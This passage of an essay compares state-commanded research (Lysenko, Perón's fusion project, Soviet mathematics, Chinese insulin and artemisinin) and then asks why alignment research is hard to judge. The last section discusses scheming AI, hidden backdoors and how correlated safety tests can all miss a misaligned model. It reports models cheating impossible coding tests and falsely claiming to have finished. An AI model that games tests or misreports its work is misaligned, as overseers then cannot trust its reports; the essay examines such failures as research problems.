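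In December *The New York Times* published an unconfirmed report that the government had dismissed all 300 workers and arrested Richter. Any arrest was brief. Losada says the government gave him a house in the province of Buenos Aires, where he lived until 1991. An official inquiry after Perón's overthrow put the project's cost at 62.5 million pesos. Gaviola and others repeated a figure of 1,000 million, which Hurtado and Souza dismiss as fantasy.

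It is still unclear how much Richter believed his own claims. The commissions called the work a fraud, the physicists who spoke to *Time* suspected an honest mistake, and a 2003 article argued that he knew little nuclear physics but had some original ideas about heating gases. Perón could stop funding the project without knowing which of them was right.

### Measurable and actually checked

A result is measurable if some measurement could show whether it is true, but it has been checked only when somebody makes that measurement independently and the superior hears the answer. Lysenko's yields were measurable for more than thirty years, but nobody checked them this way. Richter's fusion was much harder to measure, yet a few physicists checked it within weeks.

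Lysenko's work on wheat broke one of the four conditions, that the people being judged must not control the test. He and his supporters decided what to try and which results to publish, and the farms that sent in the numbers depended on officials who favoured him. Wheat meets the other three conditions well in principle, because a government can choose its test before sowing, a minister can read a weighing scale, and the result comes with the harvest. But Lysenko's control weakened these conditions too. The test was no longer fixed once he could replace a failed method with a new promise, and the leadership could not use a correct result that nobody dared to report.

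Huemul had two problems that no change of management could fix. A layman could not see fusion in the laboratory, and electricity from a power plant, which he could have seen, was always about two years away. Perón might have kept waiting, as Soviet officials did with steam engines. The project ended because Iraolagoitía took the demonstration off the island and let people who did not work for Richter look at it. Perón couldn't follow the physics, but he could see that successive groups of physicists had reached the same conclusion.

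Some of these physicists wanted public money for their own kind of physics, and Gaviola had opposed the government's approach for years. Any ruler who relies on experts has to wonder about their motives too. But Báncora's finding was hard to dismiss because any other physicist with an arc and a counter could repeat it.

Perón also judged badly. He ignored Gaviola's offer in 1950, announced a triumph on Richter's word and took more than three years to allow a proper inspection. But the two projects also differed in ways unrelated to verification. Lysenko supported a policy that Stalin had staked his rule on, and thousands of people came to owe their careers to Lysenko. Richter had a small staff on an island, and a fusion plant that produced no electricity was of little political use to Perón after the first headlines. Argentina's physicists could also leave or complain in public at much less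 risk than Soviet geneticists. With only two cases, we can't say how much each difference contributed.

If crop yields count as verifiable, then the Soviet state commanded verifiable research from Lysenko and got false results for decades. That wouldn't refute the claim that research by command depends on verification, since verifiability could be necessary without being enough for success. But it would make verifiability much less useful for predicting how a project will turn out. It seems better to ask who will run each project's test and what will happen to them if they report bad news.

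### How typical was Lysenko?

Historians advise against judging all Soviet science by Lysenko. Siegelbaum, in *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*, considers the story more complicated, and its outcome less typical of Soviet science, than people often recognise. Gordin and colleagues compare several regimes that wanted science to fit their ideology, and conclude that no state came close to imposing this on science as a whole. Lysenko's followers never extended their influence beyond biology and agriculture. Soviet physicists fought off similar attacks on modern physics, partly because the leadership needed them for nuclear weapons.

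Ideology also did not always ruin the work. Gordin and colleagues cite the historian Loren Graham, who argues that some Soviet scientists drew freely on dialectical materialism, the official Marxist philosophy of nature, and that it sometimes helped them to reason. Others added political phrases to ordinary research to protect or promote it. A superior who judged such work by its politics would have approved good science for reasons unrelated to its quality.

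Even Huemul left something useful behind. Iraolagoitía stayed in charge of atomic research, hired competent people and did not require them to join the ruling party. In 1955 he signed an agreement to open a physics institute at Bariloche that used the facilities and equipment Richter had left. The institute began with 15 students and was later named after Balseiro. Puglisi reports that the commission's scientists had discovered about 20 radioactive isotopes by 1955.

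In Nazi Germany, two Nobel laureates, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, campaigned for an "Aryan physics" free of Jewish influence, but they lost. Established scientists such as Heisenberg won the support of powerful officials by offering help with weapons. Those officials couldn't judge quantum mechanics, just as Stalin couldn't judge genetics, but they knew they wanted weapons, and Lenard and Stark had none to offer.

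The regime also wanted scientific support for its racial doctrine. Many doctors and biologists were eager to supply it, but they could not find proof that an Aryan race was superior. In 1935, when the government had to define in law who was a Jew, it fell back on religion.

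## Does command research ever succeed when superiors cannot judge the results?

Soviet mathematics and theoretical physics were among the best in the world for much of the twentieth century, although no party official could follow the papers. Andrei Kolmogorov gave probability theory its modern foundations in 1933. Lev Landau explained why liquid helium flows without friction near absolute zero, and won the Nobel Prize for physics in 1962. Grigory Margulis won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 1978. Foreign specialists awarded both prizes and had no reason to flatter the Soviet government. These fields are therefore a serious counterexample to the claim that command research succeeds only when superiors can verify the results.

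### How specialists kept the job of judging

Any competent mathematician can check a proof with pencil and paper, even one who dislikes its author. A false theorem is unlikely to last for decades if mathematicians are free to criticise each other. Theoretical physicists have to wait for experiments to test their theories, but foreign laboratories could run these as well as Soviet ones.

Soviet officials mostly left specialists to check scientific results. Kojevnikov (2019), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, traces the arrangement to Lenin, who left the specialized problems of physics to experts and reserved the interpretation of physics for philosophers and politicians. Physicists could still get into trouble over interpretation. Soviet critics attacked models of a finite universe, for example, because nobody had found an acceptable Marxist reading of them.

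Specialists also had a large say in who joined the Academy of Sciences. Between 1928 and 1932, the government forced through several elections to bring the Academy under political control. Communist candidates set off an open fight in the social sciences. In physics, four senior men from different institutes became full members, and each obtained three junior memberships for his closest collaborators. Kojevnikov infers from this even split that the physicists had privately made a deal.

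Sergei Vavilov, brother of the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, ran the Academy's physics institute and became president of the Academy in 1945. Its physicists remembered him for finding money, handling the politicians and not interfering in the laboratories. He also wrote praise of Stalin when the occasion required it.

A specialist with political access could sometimes rescue a colleague. The secret police arrested Landau in 1938. Piotr Kapitza, who had discovered the strange behaviour of liquid helium, wrote to the leadership that he needed Landau to explain it, and Beria released Landau in 1939 on Kapitza's personal guarantee. Beria could act on Kapitza's judgment of Landau's physics without being able to judge it himself. Nobody rescued the theorist Matvei Bronstein, whom the police shot in 1938.

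### Did the bomb protect physics?

After Lysenko's victory in August 1948, physics seemed likely to be next. The Ministry of Higher Education and the Academy planned a national conference for 600 people, and its organising committee held 41 sessions in three months. The draft resolution accused Landau and Abram Ioffe of servility towards the West, and others of spreading idealism, the view that mind is more basic than matter. The conference was due to open on 21 March 1949 but never did. On 9 April the secretariat of the party's Central Committee postponed it indefinitely.

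Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics* gives the usual explanation, that the conference was going to reject relativity and quantum mechanics until Kurchatov, the head of the bomb project, complained to Beria. Landau joked that the survival of Soviet physics was the first case of successful nuclear deterrence. The Independent's *Obituary* of Khariton repeats the joke and adds that Khariton could telephone Beria and tell him not to exile a colleague he needed. Vizgin's *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (1999) also connects the physicists' defence of modern theories with the history of Soviet nuclear weapons.

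Kojevnikov found no document to support the story about Kurchatov. He points out that Kurchatov had not yet exploded a bomb, that nobody could safely argue that correct philosophy would harm physics, and that there is no sign that Beria or Stalin took part in the decision. He thinks somebody stopped the conference by a bureaucratic manoeuvre. He also doubts that the conference would have banned any theory. The main quarrel was between physicists at Moscow University and those at the Academy, and the conference would probably have changed who held the best positions.

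The general idea that the bomb protected physicists is easier to defend than the anecdote. Kojevnikov reports that critics on the committee left people in the bomb project alone, although the draft resolution did name Landau, whose group did calculations for the project. If the bomb helped, physicists gained some freedom to do work Stalin couldn't verify because some of them were also working on something he could. Theoretical physics would then be a weaker counterexample, since the leadership had at least an indirect reason to trust the people doing it.

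Luck mattered too. In 1950 Stalin published an article on linguistics that overturned an officially favoured doctrine resembling Lysenko's and restored traditional comparative study. *Escape into the Imagination* notes that the article also condemned the whole field of semantics. Stalin had no reliable way to choose between schools of linguists, and comparative linguists happened to benefit.

### Why able people chose mathematics

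Historians have often suggested that mathematics attracted talented young people because it was relatively free from ideological interference, and Gerovitch, in *Informal Social Institutions in Soviet Mathematics*, considers this possible. If they are right, adverse selection helped mathematics, because able people driven out of biology by such interference had reason to choose a field where officials had nothing to say about the theorems.

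The state sometimes treated mathematicians badly. In 1936 *Pravda* attacked Nikolai Luzin, a founder of the Moscow school, partly for publishing his best work abroad, though he kept his membership of the Academy. After the war the authorities restricted foreign travel and access to foreign journals, and universities discriminated against Jewish applicants. Mathematicians responded by organising study circles, correspondence courses and free lectures for students rejected by the leading universities. Gerovitch's *The Kitchen and the Dacha* describes a community that did much of its research in flats and country cottages but still depended on official institutions.

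This community could be harsh. *Creative Discomfort* discusses Israel Gelfand's Moscow seminar, whose members remembered his offensive style with both admiration and revulsion. People there probably seldom accepted a weak argument just to be polite.

### How much of this was command?

One way to defend the strong claim is to deny that the state commanded these fields. It paid for them and controlled appointments, but specialists chose most of the problems. *Science as Co-Producer of Soviet Polity* (Kojevnikov, 2020) shows that Communists rejected the autonomy of science in principle and wanted the state to plan research around social needs. In practice, scientists often wrote the plans. For example, a commission made up almost entirely of engineers outside the party wrote the electrification plan of 1920. Lenin supported the plan against opposition from his own side, and the commission became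 the state planning agency.

Soviet leaders also acted on scientific advice they couldn't check, and such trust can work out well even when the specialists aren't entirely candid. In 1954 a commission of atomic experts under the minister Viacheslav Malyshev estimated that about 100 large hydrogen bombs would produce enough radiation to end human life. Nobody could test this estimate, which was probably much too low. But Kojevnikov says the commission's arguments eventually convinced Khrushchev to declare in 1956 that major wars were avoidable. Earlier, Malyshev had asked how much a hydrogen bomb would weigh and got an estimate of 3 tons, which according to the physicist Andrei Sakharov was deliberately somewhat too high. Because of that estimate, Korolev's team skipped several stages and designed a much bigger rocket.

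### Synthetic insulin

Most Soviet successes with a visible test copied something foreign, such as the American bomb, so it is unclear whether the test mattered or whether it was easier to make something that already existed. Two Chinese projects help separate these explanations because there was no finished product or process to steal.

Insulin is a small protein made of two linked chains, one of 21 amino acids and one of 30. The British chemist Frederick Sanger had worked out the order of the amino acids by 1955, but nobody had assembled a protein from its parts. Researchers in Shanghai proposed doing so in the summer of 1958, during the Great Leap Forward. Zhang (2010), a participant, recalls in the memoir *第一个在体外合成的蛋白质* that the campaign had persuaded them to concentrate on a few big subjects.

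The team first separated the chains of natural insulin and learned to rejoin them so that the hormone worked again. According to Xu, Ran and colleagues (2024) in *The Legacy of Synthetic Bovine Insulin*, this opened a clear route to synthesizing insulin and testing the product. The chemists could now join one synthetic chain to one natural chain and test whether the combination was active, without waiting until both synthetic chains were finished.

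In 1960 the project turned into a mass campaign. Several hundred people took part, many of them students, and rival teams announced one long piece of the molecule after another. Later analysis confirmed few of these claims. At a conference in Qingdao, chemists from Peking University and Shanghai discovered that one group had been working on sheep insulin and the other on cattle insulin. The Peking team had completed only a fragment of five amino acids.

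Enthusiasm wasn't enough, because errors accumulate as a chain is built. Suppose a team adds amino acids one at a time, each addition works for 90 per cent of the molecules, and nobody removes the faulty ones. The shorter chain needs 20 additions, so only 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, of the molecules will be correct. The longer chain needs 29 additions, which leaves about 5 per cent. The chemists actually joined ready-made fragments, but they still had to purify and identify the product at every stage. A party secretary who counted announcements could not tell how many molecules were correct.

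Officials later let small expert teams replace the campaign. By then, foreign competitors were close to synthesizing insulin. Science News' *Insulin Synthesis Seen* (1962) reported that a group in Pittsburgh hoped to finish early in 1963, and in 1963 groups in Pittsburgh and Aachen announced insulin with weak activity. Three Chinese teams divided the remaining work. They finished the longer chain in 1964 and the shorter one in May 1965, and on 17 September 1965 Du Yucang walked out of the laboratory with a tube of insulin crystals. When the researchers injected a mouse with the insulin, the mouse jumped in a convulsion, as animals do after too much insulin.

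An official could see the mouse jump, but he had to trust the chemists that the syringe contained no natural insulin, which they also had in the laboratory. He could have asked another laboratory to repeat the test, so the result was close to verifiable, though not as plain as an explosion. Wenhui Bao (2015) reports that the synthetic insulin was 87 per cent as active as natural insulin, and quotes the Swedish Nobel laureate Arne Tiselius, who visited in 1966, as saying that people could learn to make an atomic bomb from books, but not insulin.

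Choosing such a definite goal had a drawback. The Chinese teams made the molecule they had promised, but they did not find a far quicker way of making such molecules in general. An American, Bruce Merrifield, did so in 1963 with solid-phase synthesis, which holds a growing chain on a solid support so that chemists can wash away the leftovers after each step. Xiong's *分子生物学在中国的独特发展道路(1958—1976)* lists the method among Western achievements of the same years.

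### Artemisinin

In the 1960s North Vietnam asked China for help against malaria, because the parasites had become resistant to chloroquine, the standard drug. China launched a secret military programme at a meeting on 23 May 1967 and named it Project 523 after the date. Chinese leaders wanted a drug that would keep soldiers alive. More than 500 scientists from dozens of institutes eventually took part, and they worked through the Cultural Revolution, when universities stopped teaching normally and many scientists were persecuted.

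Tu Youyou joined in 1969 as head of a group in Beijing that searched traditional remedies. The group collected about 2,000 recipes and tested some 380 extracts on infected mice. An extract of sweet wormwood looked promising at first but gave inconsistent results. Tu then reread a fourth-century recipe with instructions to soak the plant in water and wring out the juice, with no mention of boiling. She suspected that heat was destroying the active substance, so she extracted it with ether at a low temperature. In October 1971 the new extract cleared the parasites from all the treated mice.

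The following year Tu and two colleagues took the extract themselves to check that it was safe, and then treated 21 patients on the island of Hainan. The patients' fevers fell and they had far fewer parasites in their blood, while patients on chloroquine did not recover in the same way. Other institutes obtained the pure compound, now called artemisinin, and doctors tested it on severe cases in Yunnan. Army commanders could learn within days whether the patients recovered, without having to understand the chemistry.

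The old recipe gave Tu an important clue, but so many traditional remedies failed that copying a book would not have been enough. The mouse test let the researchers cheaply reject hundreds of extracts before they treated anyone. The US Army, also facing malaria in Vietnam, screened well over 200,000 compounds and found a different drug, mefloquine. A test with visible results seems to have helped both governments, and it did not require a dictatorship.

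### Prior knowledge

Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, attribute success to how much people know before they start. A funder can have a committee choose projects at the outset, or start many and stop the bad ones when early results come in. But researchers have little reason to admit bad news if they expect him to keep paying, as Soviet officials did for steam engines. Economists call this problem a soft budget constraint. The funder then has to rely on the committee, which takes time and rejects some good ideas. Its mistakes are tolerable in a familiar field but very harmful in a new one.

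This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the mechanism. Of 100 proposals, 10 are good. Researchers learn whether their idea works in the first stage of a project, which costs 1. A good project then costs 1 more and produces something worth 20. A bad one produces nothing, and if the researchers hide that their idea doesn't work, it costs another 2 before it fails.

| Funder's situation | Familiar field: committee passes 9 good and 9 bad projects | New field: committee does no better than a lottery |
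|---|---|---|
| Can stop projects | Gains 153 | Gains 90 by starting all 100 |
| Cannot stop projects | Gains 135 | Loses 90 by starting all 100, so does best to start none |

The funder loses 18 in the familiar field and 90 in the new one by being unable to stop. This fits the Soviet bomb, which scientists knew was possible after Hiroshima, and the trouble officials had with new aero-engines. It also explains why a state might fail even when everyone would recognize success, because it can choose badly long before there are any results to judge.

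The Chinese projects fit this explanation less well. The insulin project was only partly new, since chemists knew the molecule's structure and had decided early how to rejoin its chains. But nobody in 1969 knew which plant, if any, would cure resistant malaria. The artemisinin project suggests that a quick, cheap test can make up for poor prior knowledge, because researchers can discard failures before they become expensive. Qian and Xu's explanation is therefore partly compatible with the one based on verification.

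### Money and the War on Cancer

Priority and resources helped the bomb projects, but they don't explain the difference between good research and bad. Khrushchev gave Lysenko plenty of money, while mathematicians needed little more than salaries, paper and journals. The American "War on Cancer" shows both the benefits and the limits of funding in a democracy.

In January 1971 President Richard Nixon called for the kind of concentrated effort to cure cancer that had split the atom and taken men to the moon. Campaigners had told the public that a cure was close, and some hoped to have one by the US bicentennial in 1976. The National Cancer Act, which Nixon signed that December, authorised about $1.6 billion over three years and let the National Cancer Institute submit its budget directly to the president. The cancer researcher Sol Spiegelman compared the plan to attempting a moon landing without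 knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

The campaigners had promised victory over cancer, but researchers found no general cure. The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for an ageing population, kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, largely because fewer people smoke. Treatment did improve greatly for some cancers, including childhood leukaemia, and the research taught biologists a great deal about genes and viruses.

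A layman could follow the result if he looked at death rates. Officials liked to cite the share of patients who were alive five years after diagnosis, which can rise even if nobody lives longer. Suppose doctors find a man's cancer when he is 67 and he dies at 70. He has survived three years. If they had found it when he was 64 and he had still died at 70, he would count as a five-year survivor. In 1986 the statistician John Bailar, who had worked at the institute, and Elaine Smith used death rates and concluded that the country was losing the war on cancer. They could publish this in a leading medical journal without risking arrest.

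The War on Cancer was only partly command research, because much of the money went to grants for projects that scientists had proposed. It still shows that a government can fail to get a result it has ordered and paid for, even when it can recognise the failure. How much scientists already knew explains this failure better than whether the results could be verified. A verifiable test did, however, protect against a false claim of victory.

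### Which cases people remember

Famous cases may make verifiability look more important than it is. Suppose states order 100 projects with visible results and 100 without, and 20 succeed in each group. Historians remember 15 of the visible successes, because projects like rockets make good stories, but only 2 of the invisible ones, along with 8 failures from each group. The success rate among remembered projects is then 65 per cent for visible ones (15 of 23) and 20 per cent for invisible ones (2 of 10), even though the true rate is 20 per cent for both.

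Harrison's count of Soviet aero-engine projects is less affected by this problem because it includes many forgotten ones. Nobody seems to have made a similar count across mathematics, medicine and weapons. The cases here include several well-known failures, but a random sample of projects from old state plans might show a quite different pattern.

### The cases by verifiability and prior knowledge

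| | Well understood beforehand | Poorly understood beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **Superior could verify the result** | Soviet bomb after Hiroshima: worked. Soviet jet engines based on foreign models: worked. Lysenko's crop yields: false, but no independent check reached the leaders | Soviet aero-engines, 1932 to 1946: two workable engines from about 30 projects. Synthetic insulin: worked. Artemisinin: worked. War on Cancer: no general cure |
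| **Superior could not verify the result** | Lysenko's theory of heredity: false | Soviet mathematics and theoretical physics: held up. Perón's fusion project: false |

The successes in the top left cell fit the claim about verification but give it little support, because we would also expect them from prior knowledge, money and copying. Lysenko's yields count against predicting success from verifiability alone. The top right cell is more informative. Insulin, artemisinin and the few good engines suggest that a visible test can help even without a finished result to copy, but cancer shows that it may not be enough.

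Fusion supports the claim, and Soviet mathematics and physics count against it. The bottom left cell has no independent case, because Lysenko's theory of heredity is part of the same story as a case already counted in the cell above. This is unfortunate, because the cell is one of the places where the two explanations disagree. Qian and Xu's explanation would predict that centralised funding does fairly well there, while the claim about verification would predict trouble.

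Soviet mathematics is a counterexample to the strong claim that research by command succeeds only when superiors can verify the results. It counts even if the mathematicians chose their own problems, because a ruler who wants good research can leave that choice to specialists, and a claim about how he can succeed should cover that option. The weaker claim, that verifiability helps, is still plausible, though the evidence for it is a small and badly selected set of cases.

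A ruler who can't verify results may still get good ones if competent specialists can check each other's work and he lets them report what they find. But he has to know which specialists to leave alone. Stalin, who could judge neither mathematics nor biology, mostly left the mathematicians to themselves but handed biology to Lysenko.

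## Why is alignment research hard to judge even for experts?

Soviet mathematics flourished under officials who couldn't read it, because mathematicians could check each other's proofs. Alignment researchers can also check much of each other's work, such as the code for an experiment. They have far more trouble judging whether a particular AI system is safe to use, which is the question a government would most want answered.

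Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute explain why even experts find alignment research hard to judge in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They examine a plan to let AI systems gradually take over alignment research, with each generation helping to make the next one safe. They argue that even if the AIs doing the research don't sabotage it, the plan could lead people to release a dangerous system that they sincerely believe is safe. Much of the argument also applies to human researchers.

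### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea they take from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear criterion of success, and experts reliably agree on whether it has been met. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such a criterion, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

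Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can recognise a picture of a bus, though it is hard to say exactly what makes it one. Others cause trouble because people systematically misjudge them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

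Alignment research involves more fuzzy judgements than making AI more capable. To improve a model's capabilities, researchers can score it on a benchmark, change the training and try again. But they can't safely test whether a powerful model would cause serious harm by giving it the opportunity, so they have to rely on proxies, measurable things that stand in for the property they care about. For example, they can test whether the model answers questions honestly, look for signs of deception in its internal workings, or try their methods on a weaker model. Someone then has to judge how strongly a good result suggests that the model will behave well in use.

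The last step is to combine all this evidence into what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment. In their plan, this is the estimated probability that the next AI system is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment could be a formal report or just one person's judgement.

A useful assessment of misalignment risk has to be calibrated, so that about one in a hundred of the systems given a 1 per cent risk is misaligned. Weather forecasters can check their calibration by counting how often it rained on the days when they gave a 30 per cent chance of rain. AI developers will have only a few generations of systems to count, and if a system hides its aims well, they won't know whether to count it as misaligned.

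### Errors that nobody can safely discover

Scientists have often misjudged ideas, but physics has made enormous progress because physicists kept testing ideas and dropping the ones that failed. This process works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. Bowkis and colleagues think it could fail altogether for aligning very capable systems. If an assessment is too optimistic, the developer may release a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

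Their colleague Charlie Griffin calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). Researchers usually learn by trying something, observing the outcome and adjusting, which works only when the outcome is tolerable. Mikhail Kaganovich could tell his steam engineers to smash a bomber if it proved whether their engine worked, but a government can't give researchers the same permission when a failed test might be a catastrophe.

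This doesn't yet apply to most alignment work. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' intentions appear in their reasoning or their behavior is obviously deceptive. So researchers can still correct many mistakes, but they can't confirm that methods developed on these models will also work on systems more capable than people.

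### Three tests with the same blind spot

Suppose a developer gives a model three safety tests, each of which misses a misaligned model 20 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all three tests miss it 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the errors are fully correlated, the second and third tests miss exactly the models that the first one misses, so all three miss a misaligned model 20 per cent of the time.

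Suppose also that the model was as likely to be misaligned as not before the tests, and that an aligned model always passes. Let m be the probability that every test misses a misaligned model. If the model passes them all, then

probability of misalignment = m / (1 + m)

With independent errors, the remaining risk is 0.008/1.008, or about 0.8 per cent. With fully correlated errors, it is 0.2/1.2, or about 17 per cent. That is about 21 times as high, even though the test results and the accuracy of each test are the same in both cases.

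Real tests will probably fall in between. If one misaligned model in ten has a trait that defeats every test, and each test independently misses one in nine of the rest, then each test still misses 20 per cent of misaligned models overall.

| Tests passed | Risk if errors are independent | Risk if one misaligned model in ten defeats every test | Risk if errors are fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
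| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 9.2% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 9.1% | 17% |

With a partial blind spot, seven more tests lower the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. A developer who wrongly assumed the tests were independent would think they had made the model almost certainly safe.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong. Errors are also correlated when studies share methods or reviewers share biases. Using AIs as researchers adds to the correlation, because copies of one model have the same weights and training data.

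Experts can spot some of these connections, for instance when two papers use the same technique for examining a model. But checking papers in pairs isn't enough. Suppose three tests each miss half of all misaligned models, and a quarter of those models get past both tests in any pair. If the tests were independent, an eighth would get past all three. But if the third test always failed when the other two did, a quarter would, and comparing the tests two at a time wouldn't reveal this.

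Correlations between papers' errors can also appear suddenly. Several papers might assume that a model can't interfere with its own training, which may be true until a more capable model learns how. Engineers who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have proposed mapping such dependencies in a network of probabilities, but somebody still has to supply the probabilities. Relying on a few key papers simplifies the calculation but makes the result depend on who chose them.

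### Mistakes made by AI researchers

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones human reviewers don't notice. AI systems also make mistakes that a person rarely would. For example, an AI running an experiment might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being studied that it was in a test. Reviewers may also face far more papers than they can read carefully, and some future arguments may be too difficult for any human to follow.

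There is already evidence of the milder problems. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that AI systems often oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for models available in spring 2026. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. People caught these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, but with a real research question they wouldn't know beforehand what an honest answer looked like.

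### Carlsmith's case for optimism

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about much of the field. He divides research by how people can evaluate it.

In what he calls "number-go-up" work, experts check whether some quantity improved. Alignment researchers do this when they try to reduce how often a model flatters its users or cheats on tests. In "normal science", experts ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. He counts mathematics as normal science because its methods of checking are so strong. When experts have to judge "conceptual research", such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue about it.

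Whether Carlsmith counts research as conceptual depends on how others can check it, not on how profound it is. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith wouldn't call it conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

Much alignment research is normal science by this definition. Researchers have shown that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, and tested whether auditors can find a hidden objective in a model. Other researchers can repeat these experiments and argue about the results. Carlsmith thinks alignment researchers are in some respects better placed than biologists or neuroscientists, because they can inspect every part of a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer.

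He is much less confident about conceptual work, where people have a poor record of agreeing. Conceptual alignment research includes identifying new dangers, planning overall strategy and criticising methods that nobody can test yet.

But he argues that progress on empirical work can help with the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and measure whether an AI system helps those readers do better. They could also withhold recent results in string theory from an AI system's training, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the system to reach the same results. Because the answers are already known, researchers can tell which checking methods work.

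Carlsmith also separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it, much as Ouchi distinguished measuring output from watching behaviour. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because he doubts the suspect could have invented it. The same alibi would be much less convincing from a superintelligent suspect. So a reviewer who can't fully assess a piece of research may still trust it if he has good evidence about how its author behaves on other tasks.

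In a discussion of his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith accepts that people have to interpret the tests and decide which measurements come closer to what they care about. He thinks rich experimental feedback helps them do this, as it does in other sciences. In the essay, he also grants that a safety case is partly conceptual, because people have to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about this step. They disagree with Carlsmith less about individual experiments than about how far success with experiments will carry over to the final judgement.

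### Is checking easier than producing?

This disagreement goes back to at least 2022, when Leike, then at OpenAI, wrote *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He proposed building an AI system just good enough to speed up alignment research, instead of trying to solve the whole problem directly. People could then spend their time evaluating its work.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objected in the discussion below the post that this would reward proposals for looking good to a reviewer, including proposals that fooled the reviewer. He cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. He argued that only a small fraction of all possible ten-page documents that look like good alignment proposals are actually good.

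Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the same count would apply to documents written by people, yet people sometimes write good ones. Wentworth answered that a human author can examine his own reasoning as well as the finished text. Christiano thought the difficulty of evaluation varied by field, with mathematics very easy to check and alignment somewhere in the middle. Wentworth agreed that it varied, but said mathematics and physics were easy to check because they had precise definitions of what they studied, which alignment still lacked.

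Another participant brought up cryptography. Designing AES, a widely used cipher, may have taken only a tenth as much work as learning what makes a cipher good, and nobody can yet prove that AES is secure. Christiano still thought that recognising a good cipher is clearly easier than inventing one.

Leike thought people alone probably couldn't reject every bad proposal, but he was fairly optimistic that people with AI assistants could evaluate proposals better than they could produce them.

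*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022) argues that judging work is generally easier than doing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. The essay's best evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet separate committees agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject.

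That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree on about 62 per cent, mostly by rejecting the same ones. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since reviewers can share a bias. Leike himself said the result was about whether a paper gets into the conference, not necessarily whether it advances knowledge.

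He named two further weaknesses. A malicious author can hide flaws that an honest one would never create, for instance by planting a back door in a model through the random numbers used to train it. Checking may also be much harder without feedback from the world. A reviewer who can't safely run a piece of code might find it easier to write it from scratch than to find a hidden flaw.

Some of this dispute arises because one side is discussing the effort of checking and the other its reliability. Checking can take far less effort than producing and still let through too many errors. Suppose a reviewer checks each proposal in 1 per cent of the time it took to write, accepts every sound one and rejects 90 per cent of the flawed ones. If he receives 100 flawed proposals for every sound one, he will accept 11 of every 101, and 10 of those 11 will be flawed. Christiano and Leike could therefore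 be right about the effort even if Wentworth is right that the reviewer shouldn't trust what he accepts.

Wentworth developed his objection in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), using a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. He compared this client to people who hope to delegate alignment. A client who doesn't know the subject may not notice that the work is bad, so he can't improve it by trial and error. Wentworth advised the client to learn more about the subject, because even partial knowledge helps. Leike had already pointed out that if people can't recognise good alignment research, they are in trouble whoever produces it, since a human who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else.

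Since then, Leike has become more optimistic about alignment, though he doesn't claim to have solved the problem of evaluation. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported that automated audits had found large improvements in the company's models over six months of 2025. He called these audits very imperfect but the best measure available. He also wrote that his team had spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and "haven't really made much progress". He thinks researchers can still measure progress in several areas of alignment, and that AI systems can make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting results.

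A reply to that post argued that repetition wouldn't be enough, because human science corrects itself when different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may repeat the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues also make this argument, and their warning about mistakes that reviewers miss closely resembles Wentworth's 2022 objection.

### Replies to the paper

Some readers of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues think it exaggerates the danger of false confidence. They argue that people who know AI systems produce sloppy research will discount it, so a million AI-written papers might change their beliefs only as much as a few thousand human-written ones. The harm would then be wasted effort, and decision-makers would stay close to what they already believed.

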